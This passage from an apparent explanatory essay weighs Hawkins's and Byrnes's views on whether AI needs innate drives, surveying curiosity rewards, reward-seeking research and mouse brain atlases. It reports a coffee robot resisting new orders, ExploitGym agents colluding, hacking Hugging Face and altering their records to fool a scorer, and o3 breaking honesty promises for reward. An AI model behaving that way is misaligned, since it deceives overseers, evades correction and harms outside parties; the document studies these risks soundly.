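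These results make Marblestone's argument for intermediate rewards more precise and show its limits. Jonathan Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that the extra rewards make up for an agent's weaknesses, such as a short planning horizon or too little time to learn. An agent that knew the rules of the grid and could plan far enough ahead would work out that it had to drink before it could eat, so a reward for eating would be enough. A learner should therefore need fewer drives beyond its actual goal if it learns better and knows more at the start.

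### One drive or several

If an agent has several needs, its designers can combine the rewards for them into one or keep them separate. Zack Dulberg and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Having Multiple Selves Helps Learning Agents Explore and Adapt in Complex Changing Worlds*. Their simulated agents had to keep several bodily levels near their set points, with rewards modelled on Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The standard agent had one network that learned from the total reward. The modular agent had a separate network for each need, trained only on that need's reward. It added up the networks' scores for each action and took the action with the highest total.

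Suppose the hunger network assigns a value of 3 to going left and 1 to going right, while the thirst network assigns 0 to left and 2.5 to right. The sums are 3 for left and 3.5 for right, so the agent goes right and drinks. Drinking might then lower the thirst network's value for going right to 0.5. The sums become 3 for left and 1.5 for right, so the agent turns round and goes left to eat.

The modular agents did better than standard agents when the surroundings changed and as the number of needs went up. They also explored more without being programmed to. Designers usually make a standard agent explore by having it act at random some of the time. The modular agent tended to move elsewhere to meet its least satisfied need, so it saw more of the world as a side effect.

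This is good evidence that separate drives can make a learner more competent, at least when it has to look after a body. It isn't evidence that a learner needs such drives, since both kinds of agent had the same bodily needs and differed only in how they learned from them. The advantage would presumably shrink for a machine with a single clear task, such as proving a theorem, because it wouldn't have to balance competing needs like water and salt.

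### Rewarding curiosity

Engineers have studied curiosity more than any other innate drive, in large part because of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. To score at all, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a rope, jump over a rolling skull and pick up a key. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN, a program that had learned to play many other Atari games well, scored zero. It began by pressing buttons at random, which almost never gets the player to the key.

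Marc Bellemare and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, gave a program playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely met. The bonus falls roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the program has been in a similar situation, so the hundredth time earns about a tenth as much as the first. The program explored 15 of the 24 rooms in the game's first level with the bonus, compared with two without it. Yuri Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a different novelty bonus and averaged about 8,000 points, well above the average human score.

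These programs added a curiosity reward to the game's own points. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a larger test also by Burda and colleagues, removed the points. Agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, got a reward only when they failed to predict what would happen next. Many still played fairly well. An agent in *Super Mario Bros.* completed several levels, apparently because finishing a level was the only way to see anything new.

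This may be due as much to the design of video games as to curiosity. People design games so that a player who makes progress sees new things and a player who dies returns to a familiar beginning. In such a game, avoiding boredom is nearly the same as winning. Byrnes's worry about a program that studies the shapes of clouds forever concerns a world where nobody has linked novelty to progress.

The same study included a case in which curiosity fails. The researchers put a television on the wall of a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to a new random picture. The agent explored the maze far more slowly, because it could never learn to predict the next picture and so kept being rewarded for changing the channel. Suppose the screen instead shows 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so if the reward is the square of the error, the screen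 gives a reward of 0.25 every time the agent looks, however often it has looked before. A corridor might give a larger reward at first, but that reward falls to zero as the agent learns what is round the corner.

One remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its prediction error rather than for the error itself. Such an agent would stop watching the television, because its predictions there never improve, and would leave the corridor once it had nothing left to learn there. However, progress is hard to measure reliably when the agent has seen each thing only a few times.

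Recent work has applied both ideas to language models. In *CDE*, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with a bonus for answers to which the model assigned low probability and for problems on which its estimates of value disagreed. The bonus raised scores on a set of competition problems by about three points over the usual training. That gain is useful but small compared with the difference between two rooms and 15. Unlike an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random, a language model has already been trained on a large part of what people have written.

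Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Absolute Zero* and had a language model invent its own programming exercises. The model both set the problems and solved them, and a computer ran the code to check the answers. The reward for setting a problem was 0 if the solver always failed or always succeeded, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. For example, a problem solved in two attempts out of eight earned 0.75. Problems whose answers were pure chance would also be of no use, so the designers allowed only programs that give the same output every time, which excluded the noisy television from the start.

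The model improved at mathematics and programming without any exercises written by people. But it began as a pretrained model and had two engineered rewards, and its designers chose code as the subject of the exercises.

It is also unclear whether curiosity belongs with the brain's subcortical drives. A circuit in the hypothalamus can detect low blood sugar directly, but only the parts of the brain that make predictions can detect that a prediction has failed. A reader asked Byrnes whether curiosity might therefore come from the organisation of the cortex. He answered that signals from the cortex certainly feed into the calculation of reward, and that it is a little arbitrary whether to attribute curiosity to the cortex or to the system that calculates reward. The distinction hardly matters to engineers, who can compute a novelty bonus in whichever part of an agent they like.

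### Theorems without a hypothalamus

By late 2026, the strongest AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also produced with the help of AI, followed in November.

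No one gave these systems hunger, thirst, a fear of heights or a wish for company, yet they became highly capable. This refutes the claim that high ability requires drives like those evolution gave animals, at least for abilities that a system can exercise by reading, writing and calculating.

Byrnes claimed only that a smaller set of drives was necessary, chiefly curiosity and a tendency to attend to people and language. The new systems are a harder test for that view, which holds only in a modified form.

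A language model doesn't need a drive to attend to speech, because its developers give it only language (and some pictures and sounds). It also doesn't need to explore to find out which patterns are worth learning, because the people who wrote its training data had already followed their own curiosity, and they wrote more about chemistry and each other than about the shapes of particular clouds. The choice of data therefore does much of what Byrnes expected innate drives to do early in training. Nobody chooses data this thoroughly for an infant, and nobody would for a robot that had to learn everything from its own cameras.

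AlphaZero, by contrast, learned chess without any human games. But the Thousand Brains Project points out that part of its success came from an explicit model of the board's states, and most of the world doesn't come with such a model. Human writing gave the first system something an animal has to acquire, and the rules of chess did the same for AlphaZero.

Whether a capable learner needs any reward at all is a separate question, but the developers of current systems do use it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually clear example. The company took a pretrained language model and rewarded it only for giving a correct final answer and for using the required format. These rewards were simple and did not resemble an animal's drives, yet the model's first-attempt success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

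One could reply that the models had already learned the ability by imitation, and that reward only made it more dependable. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, let models try each problem many times. The models trained by reward did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts, the models that were only pretrained solved as many problems or more. A pretrained model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

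The result from Yue and colleagues is a serious argument against the idea that reward creates ability, but they tested early models trained this way, and it may not hold for later systems that have found new proofs. Something also still has to pick the one correct answer out of the 256, and it needs a standard of success to do so. In mathematics, a proof checker can do this. The checker isn't a drive, and the model need never receive a reward from it, but it does for the whole system part of what a reward function does for a learner, which is to distinguish successful results from failures.

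A learner also needs a source of problems to work on. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that another of the company's models was given about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt for each, and solved or made progress on 372 of them. In one respect the model resembles the professor with the damaged caudate, who answered well when someone asked him a question. But the model could then keep going through a long piece of work, which those patients often can't. Training with rewards for finished solutions is a likely reason, but confirming this would require a comparison with an equally able model that had no such training.

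A decisive experiment would need a learner that became good at a wide range of tasks without human text, reward of any kind or rules supplied in advance. Monty is the closest example in this debate, but it relies on its designers' rules for moving and has so far learned mostly to recognise things.

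## Whether danger comes from evolved drives or from pursuing any goal

A machine that becomes competent without an animal's drives might also lack an animal's vices. Hawkins expects this, but Byrnes doesn't. Both hold that a model of the world has no goals of its own, a point Hawkins makes by comparing it to a map. They disagree about what happens once somebody connects the model to a source of goals.

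Hawkins wants his machines to work, so somebody will have to connect them to a source of motivation. He writes that nobody would want to send a team of robots to build on Mars, only to find them lying in the sunlight all day. Byrnes concludes that the whole system has to be safe, including whatever motivates the robots to build.

### The Judge

Byrnes recasts Hawkins's story of the hungry animal and the tigers as a machine with two components. A cortex-like learner proposes plans, as the neocortex proposes routes to food, and a component he calls the Judge approves or rejects them, as the older brain areas reject the route past the tigers. Evolution gave the animal its Judge, and Byrnes asks what code an engineer should write for the Judge in the robots on Mars. He says that he doesn't know and that Hawkins's book doesn't answer the question either.

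Byrnes argues that the Judge can't be an intelligent machine that understands the world, because such a machine would need goals of its own, and the engineers would again have to work out how to set them. He therefore assumes that the Judge is a fairly simple program, which has to score plans it can't understand.

Suppose a robot needs an oxygen machine for the colony. The machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there is none left. The robot's cortex-like learner generates several places to look. The Judge should approve the promising ones, but it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes proposes that the Judge record which patterns of activity in the learner have led to good outcomes. It starts with a rule that gives the finished colony a score of, say, 10. When the learner generates a plan in which an oxygen machine leads to a colony, the Judge stores a score of 9 for the "oxygen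 machine" pattern. The gear then gets 8.1 and the lubricant about 7.3. Value spreads backward as in temporal difference learning, but through imagined plans. Byrnes thinks the brain has a mechanism of this kind.

Such a Judge can fail in two ways. The first, which researchers call outer misalignment, is that its rule may not match what the designers wanted. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company and whose Judge measures only the share price. Like his bank-balance drive, this works well until the machine has learned enough to cheat, here by breaking into the stock exchange's computers and stopping anyone from repairing them. Byrnes concedes that anyone could see the problem with maximising a share price, but the designers would have to express a better goal in simple code too. The Judge would still contain only an approximation of that goal, and a capable planner may find plans for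 which the approximation is wrong.

The Judge's stored scores can also diverge from its rule, which researchers call inner misalignment. If the colony switches to an oxygen machine that needs no lubricant, the rule no longer gives a reason to collect lubricant, but the stored score is still 7.3. Experience could correct the score, as long as the robot keeps having the relevant experience. A robot that could foresee the correction might avoid it, because it would still be choosing its plans by the old scores.

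Byrnes uses Hawkins himself as his example of this second failure. *A Thousand Brains* has a subsection called "How the neocortex can thwart the old brain", and Hawkins plainly approves of the thwarting. His goals now conflict with the drives that shaped them. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins can plan this cheerfully and yet be baffled that anything could go wrong when engineers give a machine a similar motivation system.

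The example is good but not decisive. In Byrnes's own theory, Hawkins's love of knowledge also depends on innate drives, so the example could be a conflict between two drives, and a machine with only one drive wouldn't have that conflict. The example does show that a designer who installs a drive can't assume the finished mind will approve of it.

A machine might also settle such a conflict permanently. Byrnes says that reading about gestation crates, narrow cages for pregnant pigs, makes him resolve to stop eating pork, but the resolve always fades. If he could edit his neocortex, he might make the resolve permanent before it faded. A machine with that power could weaken one competing goal after another until it pursued a single goal fanatically. Byrnes presents this only as a possibility, and adds that he might instead foresee the danger and throw away the editing device.

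The Judge needn't be simple, since Byrnes accepts that a trained network could do its job. He said it could even be a tower of AI systems supervising one another, though he didn't know what to put at the bottom. When companies use one language model to grade another, the grader has the concept of a lubricant, which removes part of the difficulty. But it can still make mistakes, so its grades only approximate what the developers want.

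Hawkins also expects designers to add safety features, such as the automatic brakes in his car. Byrnes favours such features but thinks the comparison is misleading, because a car doesn't try to defeat its brakes. Engineers might add a module that stops a robot from copying its own software. If the robot has a reason to copy itself, it will look for a way round the module, which is much less intelligent than the robot. The engineers could try to make the robot want the module to work, so that it would repair a broken one, but this again means installing the right motivation. They could also try to build a barrier that no machine could break. Byrnes cites one such proposal, by Marcus Hutter and colleagues, which involves airtight chambers, Faraday cages and laser interlocks.

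### The coffee robot

Hawkins thinks a machine would resist new instructions only if somebody designed it to. The argument from instrumental convergence, usually credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that an ordinary goal can lead a machine to resist. Byrnes uses the Judge to work through an example, popularised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of a robot that has to fetch coffee.

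The robot's rule gives 1 point if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The robot sees its owner coming and predicts that she is about to ask for tea instead. It considers two plans:

- If it keeps listening, it will receive the new order and the coffee will never arrive, so this plan scores 0.
- If it switches off its microphone, it has perhaps a 95 percent chance of delivering the coffee, so this plan scores 0.95.

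The Judge approves the second plan. Nobody programmed the robot to disobey, and it has no fear of death. It would follow the order for tea once it had the new goal, but until then it evaluates the change by its old goal.

This is a good answer to Hawkins's claim that designers would have to build in the refusal to accept a second request. It doesn't answer his other objection, that the machine would also need an improbable amount of control over the world. A robot that switches off its microphone is mainly a nuisance, and how much more harm a machine could do depends on its abilities.

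Byrnes agrees that designers should use a better goal, such as "fetch the coffee unless I tell you otherwise", but says that nobody knows how to install a complicated goal precisely. If installing a goal is gradual and error-prone, it matters how many of the goals a machine might end up with would make it resist.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Suppose a robot can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or carry on and choose among three others. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, one of those three will rank highest in 75 percent of cases, and the robot will avoid the off switch. With 99 other outcomes to choose from, it will avoid the switch in 99 percent of cases.

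Critics of the theorem point out that engineers don't choose goals at random and could deliberately favour goals that involve accepting correction. The theorem also concerns agents that behave optimally, and Turner has warned against treating it as a prediction about trained systems. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) found that agents with randomly selected desires have some tendency to preserve those desires and keep choices available, but no general tendency to gain resources or improve themselves. Gallow concluded that this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. The coffee robot example shows how a goal can lead to resistance, but the theorems don't establish how often this will happen in practice.

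### The exchange on Numenta's forum

In 2020 Hawkins discussed Russell's book *Human Compatible* at a Numenta research meeting. He understood Russell to mean that a machine with an objective will always find a way to stop people from interfering, and he found this hard to believe. He said that he might pursue something aggressively himself but would stop if someone asked him to.

In a long reply on the company's forum, Byrnes agreed that "always" was too strong. A machine whose goal was to do whatever its supervisor wanted would probably accept being switched off. Others would be unable to resist, because resistance requires an ability to plan well ahead, an awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, and an understanding broad enough to connect the two. Byrnes said that safety researchers were working on ways to use each of these limits, but that nobody yet knew how to specify a machine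 that would reliably have one.

He also explained why the order of the robot's instructions matters. Someone halfway through writing a great novel doesn't want to die before finishing it. For the same reason, that person would refuse brain surgery that removed the desire to write fiction, even though they wouldn't miss the desire afterward.

Hawkins's willingness to stop is weak evidence about how the machines he proposes would behave. People who stop when asked usually care at least a little about what the other person thinks of them. In Byrnes's theory, this concern comes from an innate social drive, and Hawkins would leave such drives out of his machines.

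Hawkins's colleague Subutai Ahmad thought that a machine that obeyed anyone who spoke to it would be very dangerous. Another colleague suggested that a machine should propose its actions and wait for approval. Byrnes said this would be an enormous advance if anyone could make it work, but that a programmer would control only such things as the machine's inputs, settings and rewards, and it wasn't clear how to use those to ensure that the proposals were honest and complete.

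A forum member replied that a truly intelligent machine would have a broad model of the world, and so would have many goals and would notice the harm it was about to do. On this view, a machine that trips over a baby while fetching coffee isn't generally intelligent. Byrnes answered that broad knowledge is useful for almost any single goal, so a machine could have both. He wrote that somebody whose only goal was to build intelligent machines might learn about venture capital, management and nutrition along the way. He added that the argument doesn't depend on a single goal, because people with many conflicting goals still make long-term plans for the ones they care about most.

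In his 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show, Hawkins still dismissed the idea that machines like his would run out of control, and said that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* was badly wrong on this subject. He still saw the risk in how people apply the technology, and he described whatever receives the tasks and goals as somewhat independent of what his team is building.

This is consistent with almost everything Byrnes says about the Judge. But Hawkins treats the choice of goals as a matter for responsible users, whereas Byrnes thinks that nobody, however responsible, yet knows how to choose them. A company might give a machine a harmless task in good faith, and the machine might do something criminal to complete it. Even if one could call that a failure of application, telling people to apply the technology properly won't prevent it unless they know how.

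### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI agents now provide some evidence on this question because they have no evolved drives. If only such drives led to dangerous behaviour, we would expect these agents to behave dangerously only when people told them to.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents with ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examines more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 records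 of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

According to METR, the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task. The flaw they were supposed to use couldn't give them what they needed, which the designers of the exercises hadn't intended. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out the correct answer to every exercise. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained their answers.

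The agents therefore organised large projects to find out how the scorer worked and to deceive it. In one project they altered their own records, and about 7 percent of the records METR evaluated contained small alterations. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says OpenAI at first reported that the agents wanted to steal the solutions. But METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer.

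The agents behaved much like the coffee robot. They sought information, helpers and control over the process that would judge them, none of which was part of the assignment. Some also gained influence over others. One agent took over the organising and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. Its recorded reasoning concerned practical matters such as delegating work and avoiding duplicated effort, although an observer might call its behaviour dominance.

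Other behaviour fits less well, because some agents risked failing their own exercise by running experiments to get information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't do this. Some of them thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer, so they may have had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they put effort into helping others.

Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, METR's online post about the report, pointed out further details. One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. Another took part in the attack but vetoed a plan to trick people into helping. The report also has a section on how rarely the agents seemed motivated to avoid detection by people, as opposed to the automated scorer. The agents aimed to pass a test, and METR found none that aimed to rule over anybody.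 In these respects, Hawkins's expectations hold up quite well.

The incident is poor evidence about whether agents resist being switched off, because METR did not investigate what happened at the ends of their runs. The investigation had other limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI systems to read the records, including a model that played a small part in the incident. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was deceptive. The researchers couldn't run experiments on the model responsible for most of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, which led one reader to say that nobody should call it independent. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from redactions that METR notes.

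### What the grader wants

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover the root causes of the behaviour. The best controlled evidence of what training does to a model's motives comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), which studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its abilities, with no safety training.

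In such training, a *grader* is the automated process that scores the model's output. A model that tries to please the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend will behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They wrote two collections of false documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
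2. They trained one copy of the model on each collection, in the same format that models learn from in pretraining. A statement in the instructions might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved it or recognised it as a test.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
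|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was usually honest when it believed that honesty earned reward and usually dishonest when it believed that finishing the task did. Its written reasoning often made this choice explicit. A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern, and one with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would have broken the promise about equally often in both conditions.

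The pattern also appeared on average across 14 coding tests that were only about style, such as how to write a loop. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. Its behaviour changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a disagreement between two parties other than the grader. In a separate experiment, a smaller model trained to cheat on tests was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences than the original, with an average shift of 86 percentage points instead of 33.

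Højmark and colleagues distinguish between reward-seekers that value the grader's approval for its own sake and those that seek it as a means to something else, perhaps to avoid changes to some other goal. Only the second kind closely resembles the coffee robot, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Both could be dangerous when the grader is absent or easy to fool, because nothing then connects what the model is pursuing to what its developers want. Further training may not help much, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will get high scores.

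Reinforcement learning may not always produce reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This doesn't refute the original finding, because it was a small project for a training course and Olmo 3 differs in many ways from the model originally tested.

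### Why training might favour such a motive

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simpler model and similarly concludes that enough variety can make reward-seeking the dominant strategy, however rare it is at the start.

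A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose training has 100 rounds, split evenly among ten kinds of task, and a strategy's weight in the model's behaviour is multiplied by 1.1 each time it earns a reward. A trick that works in one kind of task earns a reward in ten rounds, so its weight grows by a factor of about 2.6. Working out what the grader rewards succeeds in all 100 rounds, so the weight of that strategy grows by a factor of nearly 14,000. Even if it started with a thousandth of the trick's weight, it would end up with about five times as much. If every round had used the kind of task where the trick works, both weights would have grown equally and the trick would have kept its lead.

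Sincerely trying to do what the developers want is also a general strategy, and training would strengthen it just as fast wherever the grader rewarded what they wanted. Reward-seeking has an advantage only on tasks where the grader rewards something else. If the argument is right, the quality of the grading is therefore very important, and training could still improve a model's motives. OpenAI researchers have reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction in realistic situations improved models' results on most of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and good behaviour.

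The model's traits before reinforcement learning also matter. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training further boosts traits that are already common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* adds that a reward function can only evaluate motives that the model tries out. The first motives a language model tries come from human text.

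### Goals, habits or imitation

There are at least three ways to explain what the Hugging Face agents did. They may have been pursuing a goal and choosing whatever means would serve it. They may have been repeating habits that reward had strengthened, without any plan beyond those habits. Or they may have been acting out motives learned from human writing.

Goal pursuit explains the most about the attack itself. The agents combined many new steps over several days, changed their approach when one failed, and chose a target because of what it might tell them about the scorer. Habit probably doesn't explain all of that. A simple misunderstanding of what people wanted also seems unlikely, because agents gave reasons for joining the attack while recognising that it was outside their assignment. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) had already found that models which cheated in METR's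 tests knew that users didn't want this.

Habits rewarded in training may explain where the goal came from and why the agents were so persistent. One reader of METR's report remarked that almost no training gives a model the chance to ask a question when a task seems wrong, let alone rewards it for asking. Agents given an impossible exercise could have reported that it was impossible, but if their training rewarded only passing scores, they would never have been rewarded for doing so. The agents' preoccupation with the scorer also fits the experiments on o3. A strong tendency to seek a good score is enough to explain both cases, without a general desire for power.

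Imitation best explains the behaviour that an agent seeking only a high score would not show. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD!" in its reasoning. Agents also appealed to fairness, commitment and honour, and took risks for one another. Human writing contains much of this behaviour, and the people who produced it have social drives. But the agents' words alone don't show that an imitated feeling caused their actions. An agent that needed help for practical reasons could use the same language because that is how people ask for help.

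The explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly true. A model could learn loyalty from text, learn from reward training that passing matters, and then plan how its group might pass. METR couldn't tell how much each contributed, and has called for investigations into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced them. A useful test would be to give the same impossible exercises to models with the same pretraining but different reward training. If only the models with heavy reward training formed alliances to cheat, imitation alone would not explain the behavior.

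The agents may have been imitating people, which slightly complicates the case against Hawkins. They have no evolved drives of their own, but they learned from text written by people who do, so the old brain may have influenced them indirectly. Hawkins could fairly say that nobody has tested a machine that wasn't trained on human text. It would be much harder for him to argue that inherited human urges caused the whole episode, because the agents' central motive was to satisfy a scorer and pass ExploitGym, which is not an evolved drive.

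### What this implies for a cortex-like machine

If imitating humans were the main danger, Monty would be safer than a language model. It learns from cameras and touch sensors, so it has had no chance to pick up human resentment or group loyalty. But it would also lack useful knowledge that a language model learns from text, such as what people usually mean by a request and which ways of fulfilling it they would object to. Its designers would have to supply this knowledge some other way.

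If the danger came from reward training, the Thousand Brains Project's plans would again be an advantage, because they limit reinforcement learning to a small role in skilled movement. A machine that is never scored on finishing a project can't learn to care about the score. This protection would weaken if the designers later found, as language model developers did, that rewarding success on long tasks made the machine much better at them.

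Leaving out reward and human text would not remove the danger that comes from pursuing a goal. Monty's planned system of goal states would work backwards from a desired condition, such as brewed coffee in the machine, to whatever has to be true first. The same kind of reasoning leads the coffee robot to resist being switched off. Monty couldn't do this at present, because it mostly recognises objects and has no model of its owner, its off switch or what will happen next week. By Byrnes's list of what resistance requires, it is safe because its abilities are still limited. Hawkins's robots on Mars would need many of the missing abilities. They would have to plan months ahead, understand their own condition and deal with obstacles that nobody on Earth had foreseen, which could include a new order from Earth.

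## Whether human drives can be copied and would produce good values

If many different goals can make a capable machine dangerous, the drives its designers give it matter a lot. To copy human drives, engineers would need to know how the brain circuits behind them work. They would also need some assurance that those circuits would produce good values in a machine, and the results in humans are mixed.

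### Counting types of neuron

In 2023 several teams published atlases of the whole mouse brain, which sort cells into types according to the genes active in each cell. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, analysed about 4 million cells and found 5,322 types, of which 5,205 are types of neuron. They also arranged the neurons in larger groups:

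| Group of neurons | Number of types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex and related areas | 517 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the cortex, striatum and pallidum | 1,051 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the habenula | 148 |
| Neurons of the hypothalamus and nearby parts of the amygdala and pallidum | 1,404 |
| Excitatory, dopamine and serotonin neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
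| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

Some types belong to two groups, so the column adds up to more than the total. Yao and colleagues found the most types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain, even though the cortex and related structures, such as the hippocampus, have 4 to 15 times the volume of the other major structures.

Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, reached a similar result with a different method. They took 4.4 million cell nuclei from 92 places in the brain and found 4,998 cell types, 97 percent of them neurons. The midbrain was the most diverse region, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla (the lower parts of the brainstem). Marblestone cites this atlas as evidence for a rich set of innate training signals.

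The numbers depend on where researchers draw the line between types. According to Yao and colleagues, the types within the hypothalamus and brainstem differ from one another less than the types within the cortex do, so researchers using a stricter standard would merge more of them. An atlas also lists cells but not what each one does. The same is true of the human brain, in which researchers have characterised more than 3,000 types of cell, according to Popular Science's *New human brain atlas is the most detailed one we've seen yet*.

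### Two ways for a brain to grow

Chen and Macosko, who also worked on the Langlieb atlas, compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of types. They propose that the two are related by a power law:

types = a × neuronsᵇ

The number of types rises more slowly than the number of neurons in the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, where b is below 1, and faster in the hypothalamus, brainstem and pallidum, where b is above 1. Chen and Macosko call these relations sublinear and superlinear but don't give values for b. With invented values, ten times as many neurons would come with about 1.6 times as many types if b were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if b were 1.2.

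Their explanation is that learning structures grow by repeating a template. What a patch of cortex represents depends mostly on its input, so the same few types of cell can handle faces in one place and music in another. The steering subsystem handles many unrelated problems, and each needs its own circuit. Chen and Macosko compare the steering subsystem to the part of a tax program that lists every rule and exception.

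Swallowing is their example of how complicated one entry on such a list can be. A circuit in the medulla has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while adjusting for breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and for what is already in the mouth and stomach. Swallowing is one of hundreds of such behaviours, and an animal can't safely learn it by trial and error.

This is a reasonable explanation of the atlases, but the scaling law compares regions within one species, so it doesn't directly show how brains changed over time. Experts disagree about that. Chen and Macosko say that learning structures have kept roughly the same number of types through evolution, while the steering subsystem has continued to gain new ones. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits for feeding, reproduction and other survival functions have changed little, and that the parts that help an animal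 adapt have diversified faster. The answer matters to anyone who hopes to learn about human kindness from mice, because if the survival circuits have barely changed, a circuit found in a mouse probably has a close human counterpart.

### What the counts mean for an engineer

These findings support Hawkins's argument that the cortex would be easier to copy than the old brain. Chen and Macosko expect general principles to help neuroscientists less with the steering subsystem than with the cortex. Their account of human evolution also agrees with his. They report that the cortex of our ancestors doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly because the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more.

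Byrnes can accept all of this and still be less reassured, because he expects the full human set of drives to be much harder to build than the few a machine needs to become capable. The diversity of cell types fits that expectation. He says a competent researcher might get those few right after a couple of tries, although doing so could also turn out to be very hard.

The atlases are compatible with both views because they list cell types, not drives. Nobody knows whether the circuits behind sympathy and approval involve a few dozen types or many hundreds, so the total of 5,000 types is a poor guide to how much work it would take to copy human social drives.

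### A circuit for loneliness

Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard has studied one social drive in enough detail to give an idea of the work involved. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) treated the need for company as something like hunger. They separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days and then reunited them. The longer the mice had been separated, the more time they spent together afterwards, though the effect stopped growing after the fifth day. An hour together satisfied the need built up over five days.

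Liu and colleagues then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing when a companion arrived. A separate group became active when the mice were reunited. Hunger and physical restraint did not activate either group, so the neurons were not simply responding to stress.

To find out whether the "isolation" neurons caused the behaviour, the researchers altered them so that light could switch them on or off:

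1. They switched the neurons on in mice that lived in a group and had no unmet need for company. The mice began to interact more.
2. They switched the neurons on for a while before a reunion. The mice then behaved as if they had been alone, and longer stimulation had a larger effect.
3. They switched the neurons on whenever a mouse entered one of two chambers. The mouse avoided that chamber.
4. They switched the neurons off in mice that really had been alone. These mice showed less interest in company when it came.

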